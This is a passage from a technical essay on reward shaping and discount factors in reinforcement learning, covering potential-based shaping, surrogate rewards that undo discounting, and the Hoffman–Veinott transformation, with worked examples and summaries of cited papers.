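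Redistribution is generally not potential-based, but it doesn't contradict the necessity claim, because it relies on knowing the transition probabilities. If the first state's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the original reward still averages 1, but the redistributed one averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any changed transition probabilities and any target values, some redistribution that was harmless under the old probabilities makes the expected rewards equal those targets wherever the probabilities have changed.

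Neither change can correct a discount that is too low. Scaling preserves the discounted ranking, and redistribution preserves each action's discounted value.

### Where the cancellation fails

The proof depends on the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) being zero or the same for every policy. In a task that runs forever, a bounded potential ensures this when γ is below 1. Every potential is bounded if there are finitely many states, but if there are infinitely many, Φ might grow as fast as γ^T shrinks along some run, and the agent would gain by following that run.

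When episodes can end, the standard rule is to set the potential of terminal states to zero. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ with showing in 2017 that a nonzero terminal potential can change which policy the agent ends up with. In the waiting task, for example, let γ be 0.9 and give the end state a potential of −2. Collecting at once then gives a shaped return of 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − Φ(start) = −0.8 − Φ(start), while waiting forever gives −Φ(start). Waiting gives the higher return, so the shaped agent never collects the reward.

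The infinite-horizon theorem avoids this because it treats the end of an episode as a state the agent stays in forever. Shaping would add a reward of 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 on each step there, and these rewards would exactly cancel the harm. Real training stops at the end of the episode, so the agent never receives them.

Even adding a constant to every reward can fail for this reason. In a task that never ends, an extra 0.2 per step is potential-based shaping with the constant potential −0.2/(1 − γ). But in the waiting task at γ = 0.9, the same bonus makes waiting forever worth 2 and collecting at once worth 1.2.

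With γ = 1, the leftover term doesn't shrink. Klassen's account of the theorem then requires that the potential be zero at the end and that every policy be certain to get there eventually. The waiting task has zero potential at the end, but an agent can avoid reaching it by waiting forever. If the waiting state has a potential of 2, each wait adds 2 − 2 = 0, while collecting adds a shaping reward of −2, for a total reward of −1. The agent therefore does better by waiting forever, which is the worst policy under the original reward. With γ = 0.9 in both the shaping term and the agent's objective, each wait would add −0.2, so waiting forever would have a discounted total of −2 and collecting would remain the better choice.

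Potentials may also change during training, for instance because the designer derives them from value estimates that are still improving. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation still works if the shaping reward for a step from time t to t + 1 is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

Each state's potential must be the same when the agent leaves as when it arrived. The sum is then −Φ₀(s₀) plus a boundary term, and the same conditions on bounded and terminal potentials apply.

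Bahrpeyma qualifies this result. If Φ depends only on time, adding time to the state restores the ordinary theorem. If Φ depends on the agent's own value estimates, any guarantee applies to a much larger process that includes those estimates, and doesn't imply that the optimal policies of the original task are preserved. A learned potential also won't be zero at terminal states unless the designer forces it to be.

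Many algorithms save past steps and learn from them again later, which causes a further problem if the potentials have changed. Suppose the two-path agent stored a run to the right when all potentials were zero, and Φ(R) has since risen to 2. If the program uses the new potential only for the state the agent arrives in, the first step gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the second step does not cancel it. Going right then appears to be worth 0.8, more than going left. The error happens to favour the better path here, but if Φ(L) had risen instead, it would have made the agent's mistake worse. Recomputing both potentials with the current Φ restores the cancellation, although the agent is then learning from a reward that keeps changing.

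### The same optimum can lead to very different learning

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measures how much shaping affects learning when it leaves the optimal policy essentially unchanged. The agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. It saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 area of the grid near it and had no memory. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocked the way. The other task replaced the wall with lava, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent learned with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, at γ = 0.99.

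Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the original reward with two potentials: the negative straight-line distance to the goal and the negative length of the shortest path to it around obstacles. They ran each combination of reward, task and view ten times for three million steps, and some additional conditions brought the total to 160 runs. They preregistered the main comparisons. The score is the average success rate over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher score.

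| Task and view | Original reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped a great deal with lava, where the unshaped agent mainly struggled to find the opening. The evidence is stronger for the smaller view (p = 0.007 against the original reward) than for the larger one (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential, which often points directly at the lava, gave no clear benefit. With a wall and the larger view, the unshaped agent already learned well, so shaping could improve it little.

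Shaping also made the agent fall into lava more often early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, about 23% of episodes ended in lava under the original reward, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line one. Setting terminal potentials to zero probably explains much of this. All other potentials are negative, so falling into lava halfway to the goal brings an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, whereas the best step forward brings about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping sum is the same for falling into lava as for reaching the goal, so lava is never the better choice, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that.

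In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and moved in loops until time ran out, while every run with the original reward learned. One possible cause was a side effect of discounting. With negative potentials, an agent that stands still receives a small positive shaping reward, because 0.99Φ is slightly greater than Φ. In the failed runs, the undiscounted sum of shaped rewards was higher for episodes that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than for those that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Shaping preserves the ranking of discounted sums but not of undiscounted ones, so the undiscounted sum of shaped rewards is a poor way to judge an agent. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to every non-terminal potential, which made the shaping reward for standing still negative, two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

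These results are consistent with the theorem. Episodes stopped after 324 steps, and γ³²⁴ is about 0.04, so the leftover term could change the gap between two policies by at most 0.08 times the largest potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, much like the bicycle reward. All 20 runs with this bonus failed. An agent could earn a discounted bonus of about 2, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal, by stepping back and forth between two squares.

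The evidence is limited to two small grids and one algorithm, and the agents could not see the map that the potentials came from. The experiment also kept γ at 0.99, so it doesn't show whether a good potential would allow stable training at a higher discount factor.

### Potential differences in language-model training

Training a language model with γ = 1 avoids distorting the objective through discounting, but a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. Some recent methods therefore reward intermediate steps with differences in potential, also using γ = 1 in the shaping.

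In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions about images and can run code, for instance to crop a picture. The model must give an answer just before running code and another afterwards. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The reward for running code is the second score minus the first, which is a potential difference if a state's potential is the score of the answer the model would give there.

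Feng and colleagues call the connection to shaping "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". They apply the signal to whole responses instead of individual steps and rescale it by comparing several responses to the same question. The scored answers only approximate a state's value. They also switch off this part of the training signal when the tool made the answer worse.

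The boundary conditions also affect the reward here. A model that is wrong at first and right after using the tool receives 1 − (−1) = 2 before rescaling, while one that was right all along receives 0, although both finish with the correct answer. Complete shaping would give both the same reward, because it would also cover the reasoning before the tool call and return the potential to zero at the end.

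In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) train models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each step of a correct proof receives a reward of 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error receive −0.05 and the rest receive −0.1. With 64 attempts per problem, one model solved 59.2% of a standard test set, compared with 57.9% when training used only the final result.

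Kim and Yun show that the rewards along any one proof can be written as potential differences with γ = 1, by setting the final potential to zero and working backwards. But this works for any list of numbers, and it can give the same state different potentials in different proofs. For example, the starting state gets a potential of −3 in a correct three-step proof and 0.25 in a failed proof with an error at the second step. The theorem needs a single potential for each state, since otherwise the −Φ(s₀) left after summing the differences depends on what the agent did. Kim and Yun disclaim any formal guarantee of optimality and use shaping only to interpret and motivate their rewards.

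## Adding expected future value to the reward

A discounted agent goes wrong because it multiplies the value of the next state by γ before comparing actions, and potential-based shaping at the same γ leaves that comparison as it was. A designer who knows V* can correct it directly, by paying the agent at each step the share of future value that the discount removes. The surrogate reward is

r̃(s, a) = expected value of [ r + (1 − γ)V*(s′) ],

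where s′ is the next state and V* is zero once the episode has ended. At γ = 0.2, for example, the agent counts only a fifth of the next state's value, and the surrogate pays it the other four fifths in advance.

### Why this restores the undiscounted values

Suppose the agent values the next state at V*(s′). Its discounted value for action a is the surrogate reward plus γ times that value, or the average of

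r + (1 − γ)V*(s′) + γV*(s′) = r + V*(s′).

This average is Q*(s, a) by definition, and its largest value over all actions is V*(s). So V* satisfies the equation that defines the agent's optimal discounted values. It is the only bounded function that does, because the largest difference between any two bounded solutions is at most γ times itself, and so must be zero when γ is below 1. The agent's optimal action values under r̃ therefore equal the undiscounted Q*.

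In the two-path task, V* is 0.5 after going left, 2 after going right and 0 at the end. With γ = 0.2 the rewards become:

| Path | First surrogate reward | Second surrogate reward | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Right | 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 2 |

The discounted agent now values left at 1 and right at 2, the same as their original totals, and would do so at any γ below 1. At γ = 0, the first surrogate rewards are already 1 and 2, so the agent needs no foresight.

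Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a reward of this kind by averaging over lookaheads of different lengths. This average can be interpreted as an agent following its own policy for a random number of steps and then handing over to an optimal policy, with a probability of 1 − γ of handing over after each step. The expected total reward equals the discounted sum of surrogate rewards. When γ is low, the handover tends to come early, so the agent needs to plan only a short stretch by itself.

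### What happens to suboptimal policies

The handover also shows how the surrogate weights mistakes. An action with an advantage of −1 lowers the agent's expected return by 1 if the agent is still in charge, which has probability γ^t after t steps. A policy's shortfall on the surrogate is therefore the expected sum of its losses, each multiplied by γ^t. If every episode is certain to end, its shortfall on the original total is the same expected sum without the γ^t factors.

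For γ above 0, one of these sums is zero exactly when the other is. The surrogate is therefore safe in a task whose episodes always end, and its optimal policies are exactly those of the original task. It can be unsafe when waiting has no penalty, because in the waiting task this reward makes collecting at once and waiting forever equally good.

Even when episodes always end, the surrogate doesn't rank all policies in the same order as total reward does. Suppose one policy loses 1 unit of total reward through a mistake on its first step, and another loses 10 through a mistake on its third. At γ = 0.2, their shortfalls on the surrogate are 1 and 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, so the discounted agent prefers the second policy even though it loses ten times as much total reward.

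This affects the choice of learning algorithm. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the same construction with an estimate in place of V*. They point out that the algorithm must choose well in every state the agent visits, not just achieve a high discounted return from the starting state. In the extreme case of γ = 0, that return contains only the first reward, so later choices don't affect it. Q-learning meets their requirement because it estimates the value of each action in each state. With the exact V*, the differences between those action values equal the undiscounted differences, however late in the episode the state occurs.

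### From policy iteration to an existence theorem

Efroni and colleagues were not trying to repair a discounted agent. Their subject was policy iteration, a planning method that computes the value v of the current policy, finds a better policy by looking one step ahead with v, and repeats. They replaced the one-step lookahead with a complete discounted problem. If β is the task's own discount factor and γ a lower one, that problem has the reward

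r + (β − γ) × expected value of v(s′).

Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary one-step method, and setting γ = β solves the original task directly. For γ between 0 and β, each round multiplies the worst-case gap between the current policy's value and the optimal value by at most (β − γ)/(1 − γ). With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the gap shrinks by at least a tenth per round.

Efroni and colleagues tested this on grid worlds with β = 0.97, running each setting five times. Planning needed the fewest simulator calls at intermediate values of γ, because a low γ requires many rounds and a high γ requires many calls per round. They also proved that when v is the optimal value, the discounted problem has the same optimal policies as the task.

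Their proofs assume β below 1. For total reward, β is 1 and the factor (β − γ)/(1 − γ) is also 1, so progress in each round is no longer guaranteed. The earlier proof for V* doesn't need this guarantee because it starts from the right values.

Two follow-up papers, *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), call the modified reward a "shaped reward". The name is a little misleading because the added term is not potential-based shaping at the agent's own discount factor.

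Tessler and Mannor turned the idea into an existence theorem for tasks with a known, finite length. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any two discount factors from 0 to 1, some surrogate reward gives an agent using one factor the same optimal policies that the original reward has under the other. The total-reward task is the case where the original discount factor is 1. Tessler and Mannor present their proof as an extension of the result by Efroni and colleagues, but their formula differs from that result in a way that limits what the proof covers.

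### Adding the optimal action's future value instead

In Efroni and colleagues' reward, the added value belongs to the state that the agent's own action leads to. Tessler and Mannor instead add the value expected after the optimal action, whatever action the agent takes:

r̃(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ) × expected value of V*(s′) under the optimal action.

Their proof relies on this extra term being fixed, in the sense that the agent cannot influence it in the current state. They also define the original reward as a function of the state alone. Under that assumption, two actions in the same state earn the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead. The agent then compares γ times the expected V*(s′) for each action, which puts the actions in the right order for any γ above 0. The resulting action values are

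V*(s) + γA*(s, a),

so the best action keeps its correct value, while the gap to every other action shrinks by a factor of γ. If the two-path task's rewards belong to states, with nothing paid at the start, going right is worth 2 at γ = 0.2 and going left 1.8. The ranking is correct, but a learner with noisy estimates has to detect a difference of 0.2 where the other formula gives it a difference of 1.

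The formula can fail when rewards depend on the action. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent chooses between an action that gives a reward of 1 now and one that gives nothing now and 1.5 on the next step. The second action has the higher total reward. The expected value after the optimal action is 1.5, so Tessler and Mannor's formula adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to the immediate reward of both actions.

| Action | Original total | Original discounted sum | Adding the optimal action's future value | Adding the chosen action's future value |
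|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | 1 |
| 0 now, 1.5 next | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 |

Adding 0.75 to both sums leaves the wrong action ahead by 0.25, as under the original reward. If the added value instead depends on the chosen action, the action with the immediate reward of 1 gets no bonus, because no reward follows it, and the agent chooses correctly. The theorem still holds for action-dependent rewards if the proof uses this version, at least for γ below 1 and episodes of known length.

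The theorem also covers γ = 0, where Tessler and Mannor's surrogate equals V*(s) for every action, so all actions tie. They need not tie if the agent receives a state's surrogate reward on arriving there, because its first reward then depends on its choice. In that case, the formula gives the value-added reward, because the optimal action in the formula is the one an optimal agent would take next.

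Tessler and Mannor illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a wall on the far side, except in a puddle in the middle, where it receives −0.5 per step. With γ below about 0.7, an agent trained on the original reward stays in the puddle and gets a total of −11, when −6.5 is possible. They plotted the surrogate computed from the optimal values and drew arrows towards neighbouring squares with higher surrogate reward. At γ = 0, following the arrows leads the agent to the wall by an optimal route.

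They also remark that the surrogate generally has to depend on time, because V* depends on how many steps remain. In Pardo and colleagues' ten-step task, jumping into the trap gives a reward of 1 and every later step gives −1. With γ = 0.9, the surrogate reward for jumping is 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.1 on the first step and 1 on the last.

### Undiscounted shaping for a discounted agent

The value-added reward is closely related to potential-based shaping after all. Suppose a designer shapes the reward as if there were no discount, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but then trains an agent with γ below 1. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) gives

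r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [r + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)] + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)].

The last bracket is ordinary shaping at the agent's discount factor. If Φ is bounded and zero at the end of every episode, this bracket doesn't affect the ranking of policies. The ranking is therefore the same as under the reward r + (1 − γ)Φ(s′), the value-added surrogate with Φ as the value estimate.

So the agent goes right only because the two discount factors differ. In the previous section, the designer used V* as the potential at γ = 0.2 and the agent still went left. With undiscounted shaping and the same potential, going left earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1 on the first step and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the second. Going right earns 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 and then 2 − 2 = 0. The discounted sums are −1 for left and 0 for right, which are the value-added sums of 1 and 2 minus the start state's V* of 2.

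With Φ = V*, the average shaped reward is the advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). An advantage reward and a value-added reward therefore produce the same ranking of policies, but their scales differ. Cheng and colleagues show that with a value estimate in a suitable range, the value-added reward keeps all values within the bounds of the original problem. The shaped version doesn't have this property, and they note that popular deep-learning algorithms are very sensitive to such changes of scale.

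Generalized advantage estimation, a widely used estimator, relies on the same identity. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use a policy gradient method to train simulated robots to maximize an undiscounted total reward. They shape the reward with an estimate of the current policy's value, then discount the shaped rewards by an additional factor, λ. If the shaping uses no discount, λ takes the place of γ in the identity. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) writes the resulting sum as the discounted rewards, plus a share of each next state's estimated value, minus the estimated value of the starting state.

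Schulman and colleagues also explain why discounting after shaping helps. Discounting the shaped rewards biases the direction of improvement only when the value estimate is wrong, whereas discounting the original rewards biases it even when the estimate is perfect. In their experiments, the best values of λ were much lower than those of the ordinary discount factor, which they attribute to this smaller bias. Their potential is the value of the current policy rather than V*, so the shaped rewards measure whether an action is better than the policy's usual behaviour. The agent improves by repeating the procedure as its policy changes.

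### Every surrogate for a chosen set of actions

The value-added reward is only one of infinitely many surrogates. To describe the others, choose for each state one or more actions that the discounted agent should regard as best. The rewards that make exactly those actions optimal are the ones that fit

r̃(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ × expected value of Ψ(s′) − g(s, a).

Here Ψ can be any bounded function of the state that is zero at the end of the episode, and g is zero for the chosen actions and positive for all others. The formula comes from rearranging the condition that Skalse and colleagues give for a reward to have a particular set of optimal actions, and g measures how far an action falls short of optimal.

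Adding γ times the expected Ψ(s′) to both sides of the formula proves one direction. Each action is then worth Ψ(s) − g(s, a), which equals Ψ(s) for the chosen actions and is less for the rest, so Ψ is the agent's optimal value function. For the other direction, given any reward that makes exactly the chosen actions optimal, let Ψ be its optimal discounted value and g be minus its discounted advantage. The formula then holds by definition, so the family contains every surrogate for those actions. If rewards may also depend on the next state, S′-redistribution gives further variants of each surrogate.

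The terms with Ψ are potential-based shaping with −Ψ as the potential. Every surrogate in the family therefore consists of penalties for the unwanted actions plus shaping, and only the penalties affect how the agent ranks policies. The table shows where several surrogates fall in the family and gives their discounted sums in the two-path task at γ = 0.2.

| Surrogate | Ψ | g for actions not chosen | Left | Right |
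|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-added reward | V* | −A* | 1 | 2 |
| Advantage reward | 0 | −A* | −1 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.1 for leaving one optimal policy | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Tessler and Mannor's formula, rewards on states | V* | −γA* | 1.8 | 2 |
| Bonus of 1 for the first step right | 1.4 at the start, 0.5 after left, 2 after right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

For the value-added reward, the formula gives 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.9 for the first step left and 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6 for the first step right, as before. The formula also explains why Tessler and Mannor's version ties at γ = 0, where all its penalties are zero.

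The penalty surrogate is the simplest of these. The designer picks one optimal policy and gives the agent a reward of 0 when its action matches that policy and a fixed negative reward when it doesn't. If the policy is deterministic and optimal from every state, the surrogate is safe at any γ below 1, because only following that policy maximizes the agent's discounted return. This works even in the waiting task, where a penalty for waiting breaks the tie that the advantage reward leaves. However, every other policy that is optimal for the original task becomes suboptimal under the surrogate.

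A flat penalty is also the same however bad the mistake is. In the two-path task with the extra option of stopping at once, the advantage reward is 0 for going right, −1 for going left and −2 for stopping, while a flat penalty of 0.1 gives −0.1 for both left and stopping. In a longer task, an agent that cannot avoid every mistake might therefore accept one disastrous step to avoid two trivial ones. Setting g equal to −A* penalizes a larger loss more than a smaller one at the same step, although late mistakes still count for less.

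In a task with n nonterminal states and k actions in each, a reward that depends on state and action consists of nk numbers. If the designer chooses a single optimal action for each state, the surrogate is determined by n free values of Ψ and n(k − 1) positive penalties, which is also nk numbers. These surrogates therefore fill a full-dimensional region of the space of possible rewards, and a small enough error in any entry leaves the same actions optimal. But if the designer wants two actions in a state to remain equally good, both penalties must be exactly zero, and almost any error breaks the tie.

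### Why existence is the easy part

Proving that a surrogate exists is easy because there are many. The penalty surrogate, however, requires an optimal policy, which is what training is supposed to find, and the value-added and advantage rewards require V*. Anyone who has V* and knows the transition probabilities can compute the expected value of r + V*(s′) for each action and choose the action with the largest, without training an agent. In the waiting task, this method also needs a sensible rule for breaking ties. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that V* "already contains all necessary long-term information for good decision making".

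Right after stating their theorem that a surrogate reward exists, Tessler and Mannor note that the agent doesn't have this reward in advance, and ask whether it can be found. They also suggest that a surrogate, once someone has done the work of obtaining it, could be reused in later training runs at a lower γ.

Knowing V* does not fully solve the task when the transition probabilities are unknown. For example, a robot might have a good estimate of how valuable each position is without knowing which motor commands lead where. It can still receive r + (1 − γ)V*(s′) after each step, because the added term depends only on the state it reached. Averaging over many steps gives the same action values as the formula with the expectation. The robot then only has to learn the immediate consequences of each action, and a short horizon is enough for that. The penalty surrogate does not leave this learning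 to the agent, because the designer must already know the right action in every state where the agent might receive a penalty.

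## Rescaling rewards by time or by state

The value-added surrogate requires V*, which a designer rarely has. A simpler construction requires only a clock. The agent multiplies a reward received at step t by γ^t, so the designer can divide that reward by γ^t beforehand:

r̃ = r / γ^t for a reward r at step t, where the first step is step 0.

Tessler and Mannor use this inverse-discount reward to prove their Theorem 2, which applies to episodes of known length and any γ above 0. In the two-path task at γ = 0.2, the rescaling leaves the first reward unchanged and multiplies the second by 5.

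| Path | First surrogate reward | Second surrogate reward | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1 |
| Right | 0 | 2 / 0.2 = 10 | 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

The discounted sums are the original totals, and the designer didn't need to know which path was better.

### Why the whole ranking survives

The proof of Theorem 2 shows that every run's discounted surrogate sum equals its undiscounted total. The theorem itself states only the weaker result that if one run has at least as high a total as another, its surrogate sum is at least as high too. A surrogate that is zero everywhere would also satisfy that. Because the two sums are equal on every run, their averages over runs are equal as well, so the surrogate ranks all policies correctly, including ones that choose at random. In the two-path task with the option of stopping, for example, it correctly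 ranks going right with probability 0.52 and otherwise stopping above going left, whereas raising γ to 0.9 did not produce the correct ranking.

The calculation applies to each run separately, regardless of how chance or the agent's choices produced it, so the designer can ignore the transition probabilities. The reverse rescaling turns a discounted task into an undiscounted one. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) describes absorbing the discount into a time-dependent reward, γ^t r.

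A designer can also cancel only part of the discount. Multiplying the reward at step t by (0.99/0.9)^t makes an agent with γ = 0.9 rank policies as an agent with γ = 0.99 would with the original rewards. If 0.99 is above the task's critical discount factor, the agent's optimal policies are also optimal for the undiscounted task.

The formula also works without a fixed episode length if the totals are finite, but it then has the same difficulties as undiscounted values. In the waiting task, collecting after t waits gives a reward of 1/γ^t, whose discounted value at the start is 1 for every t. Waiting forever has a value of 0. The optimal policies are therefore the same as for the original total, which no stationary surrogate can achieve in this task. But waiting and collecting have the same optimal value at every step, as they do without a discount.

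### The cost of very large rewards

At γ = 0.9, the surrogate multiplies a reward at step 100 by about 37,600. On the 1,000-step Hopper task, it would multiply the last rewards by about 23,000 at γ = 0.99 and by more than 10⁴⁵ at γ = 0.9. The latter is too large for the single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use.

Shrinking all the rewards by a constant factor doesn't change the ratio between late and early rewards. If a reward of 1 at step 100 stays at 1, the same reward at step 0 becomes 0.000027. A network that learns values by minimising squared errors would then give an error at step 100 about 1.4 billion times the weight of an error at step 0 that is the same size in the original rewards.

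Many implementations also clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1 to stabilise learning. In the two-path task, clipping the surrogate would leave rewards of 0.5 and 1 on the left and 0 and 1 on the right, with discounted sums of 0.7 and 0.2, so the agent would go left again. Dividing every surrogate reward by 10 first avoids this, since the rewards become 0.05 and 0.25 on the left and 0 and 1 on the right. In a long task, though, this makes the early rewards tiny. Tessler and Mannor suggest that future work could look for surrogates that stay within a clipping range and still lead to the best total.

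The inverse-discount reward may also remove much of the benefit of discounting. Suppose the agent's value estimate for the next state is wrong by the equivalent of 1 unit of original reward. Ordinary discounting shrinks this error to γ in the estimate for the current state. The inverse-discount reward makes values at the next step, and so the error, larger by a factor of 1/γ, and multiplying by γ only brings the error back to 1 original unit. Errors therefore pass from state to state as they would with no discount. The large rewards also loosen the bound on the harm from errors in an estimated transition model.

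Tessler and Mannor use the formula only to prove that a suitable reward exists, and train their agents on a learned reward instead.

### Why the ranking is lost at γ = 0

At γ = 0 the formula divides by zero, and no other reward can preserve the ranking either. Tessler and Mannor prove this with three runs that all start in state A. The agent receives each reward when it arrives in a state.

| Run | Rewards | Total |
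|---|---|---|
| A to B to C | 0, then 2 | 2 |
| A to E | 1 | 1 |
| A to B to D | 0, then −1 | −1 |

An agent with γ = 0 counts only the first surrogate reward. Two of the runs begin by arriving at B, so they tie whatever reward the designer assigns to B, and the run through E can't rank between them. A γ slightly above zero can separate the tied runs, but the rewards have to be large. At γ = 0.01, the surrogate reward is 200 for reaching C and −100 for reaching D.

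Tessler and Mannor conclude that it may not be possible to reduce every reinforcement-learning task to a series of bandit problems, in which each choice matters only for its immediate reward. That is right if the surrogate has to rank whole runs, but to make the optimal policy win, it only has to give the best action in each state the highest immediate reward. The value-added surrogate does this. At A, it gives rewards of 2 for going to B and 1 for going to E, and at B, it gives 2 for C and −1 for D, so the agent goes to B and then to C. The two runs through B are tied at A, but this doesn't matter because the agent only chooses between them once it reaches B.

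### Weights on states instead of a clock

The multiplier 1/γ^t grows throughout the episode. An older construction instead gives each state a fixed weight, but it changes the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. Veinott published the central idea in 1969 and credited it to Alan Hoffman. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2017) extended it under the name Hoffman–Veinott transformation. The paper uses costs, but the construction is the same for rewards.

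Give each nonterminal state s a weight μ(s) of at least 1, and build a new task as follows:

- The reward for action a in state s becomes r(s, a)/μ(s).
- The probability of moving from s to another nonterminal state s′ is multiplied by μ(s′)/(γμ(s)).
- Any leftover probability leads to an added absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero.

Consider a run from s₀ to s_t. The changes to its probability multiply to

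[μ(s₁)/(γμ(s₀))] × [μ(s₂)/(γμ(s₁))] × … = μ(s_t) / (γ^t μ(s₀)).

The weights in the middle cancel, much as potentials do in shaping, except that here they cancel by division. The agent's discount then removes γ^t, and dividing the reward by μ(s_t) removes the other weight. What remains is the original expected reward divided by μ(s₀). So for every policy,

discounted value from s in the new task = expected original total from s / μ(s).

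From any one starting state, the new task therefore ranks policies as the original totals do. Feinberg and Huang prove that the two tasks have the same optimal actions in every state. If the starting state is random, the two tasks' averages over starting states can rank suboptimal policies differently, because the new task divides each state's total by a different number.

### Which tasks and discount factors qualify

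The transformation makes sense only if the new probabilities from each state add up to at most 1. Feinberg and Huang guarantee this for transient tasks. With finitely many states and actions, a task is transient if some number K bounds the expected number of steps before the end, for every policy and starting state. Any γ with (K − 1)/K ≤ γ < 1 is then allowed.

To see where this range comes from, let the weight μ(s) be the largest expected number of remaining steps from s under any policy. Taking an action uses one step, so the expected weight of the next state is at most μ(s) − 1. The new probabilities therefore sum to at most (1 − 1/μ(s))/γ. Since μ(s) is at most K, the sum is at most 1 whenever γ is at least 1 − 1/K.

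Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, call a task transient if the expected number of visits to each nonterminal state is finite under every stationary deterministic policy. In a finite task, both definitions mean that the episode is certain to end whatever the agent does. The waiting task has only finite totals, but it is not transient because the agent can wait forever.

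An undiscounted task can be converted to a discounted one when it is certain to end. *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (2016) notes that if every policy is certain to reach the end, a single set of state weights makes every undiscounted value update a contraction, meaning that the update shrinks the largest weighted difference between two sets of value estimates. In a follow-up, *Reduction of total-cost and average-cost MDPs with weakly continuous transition probabilities*, Feinberg and Huang (2017) derive a shrinkage factor of at most (K − 1)/K, which is also the lowest discount factor their theorem allows.

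### A process that continues with probability 4/5

In Feinberg and Huang's example, a process stops with probability 1/5 after each step and otherwise continues from the same state. It lasts five steps on average, so μ = K = 5 and the lowest permitted γ is 0.8. If it gives a reward of 1 per step, the expected total is 5.

In the new task, the reward is 1/5 per step. At γ = 0.8, the probability of continuing becomes 0.8 × 5/(0.8 × 5) = 1, so the process never stops and the discount replaces the chance of stopping. The discounted value is 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, and multiplying it by μ gives the original value of 5. At γ = 0.9, the probability of continuing is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so the discount and the chance of stopping together still reduce future value by a factor of 0.8. At γ = 0.5, the probability of continuing would have to be 1.6, which is impossible.

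A discounted task can always be converted to an undiscounted one with the same optimal behavior by giving every step an extra probability 1 − γ of ending the episode, where γ is the discount factor. *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* (2023) gives this construction and cautions that tasks with an end state don't generally convert back, for example when the chance of ending depends on the state. This is compatible with the Hoffman–Veinott result, which uses state weights as well as a discount factor, because a single discount factor can't reproduce an ending probability that varies between states on its own.

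The equivalence holds only for expected totals. The original 4/5 process stops after one step a fifth of the time, earning a total of 1, and occasionally runs long enough to earn 20 or more. The transformed process at γ = 0.8 always gives the same discounted sum. Someone who wanted to avoid low totals would judge the two processes very differently. Su and colleagues show that for objectives that penalise variability, replacing random stopping with a discount can greatly change the optimal policy. The inverse-discount reward avoids this problem because it reproduces the total of each run.

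### A new model rather than a new reward

A designer can change an agent's rewards, but usually not how the world responds to the agent's actions. A small task with a detour shows what happens if the designer rescales only the rewards. From the start, the agent can go directly to a final room for a reward of 0, or enter a corridor for a reward of 0.4 and then walk on to the room for 0. Leaving the room gives 2 and ends the episode. The total reward is 2 for the direct route and 2.4 for the detour.

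Each state's weight is the largest number of steps remaining, which is 3 at the start, 2 in the corridor and 1 in the room. K is 3, so γ can be 2/3. In the transformed task, the direct route leads to the room with probability 1/(2/3 × 3) = 1/2 and otherwise to the absorbing state. The corridor leads to the room with probability 3/4.

| Route | Original total | Reward r/μ with the new transitions | Reward r/μ with the real transitions |
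|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Detour | 2.4 | 0.80 | 1.02 |

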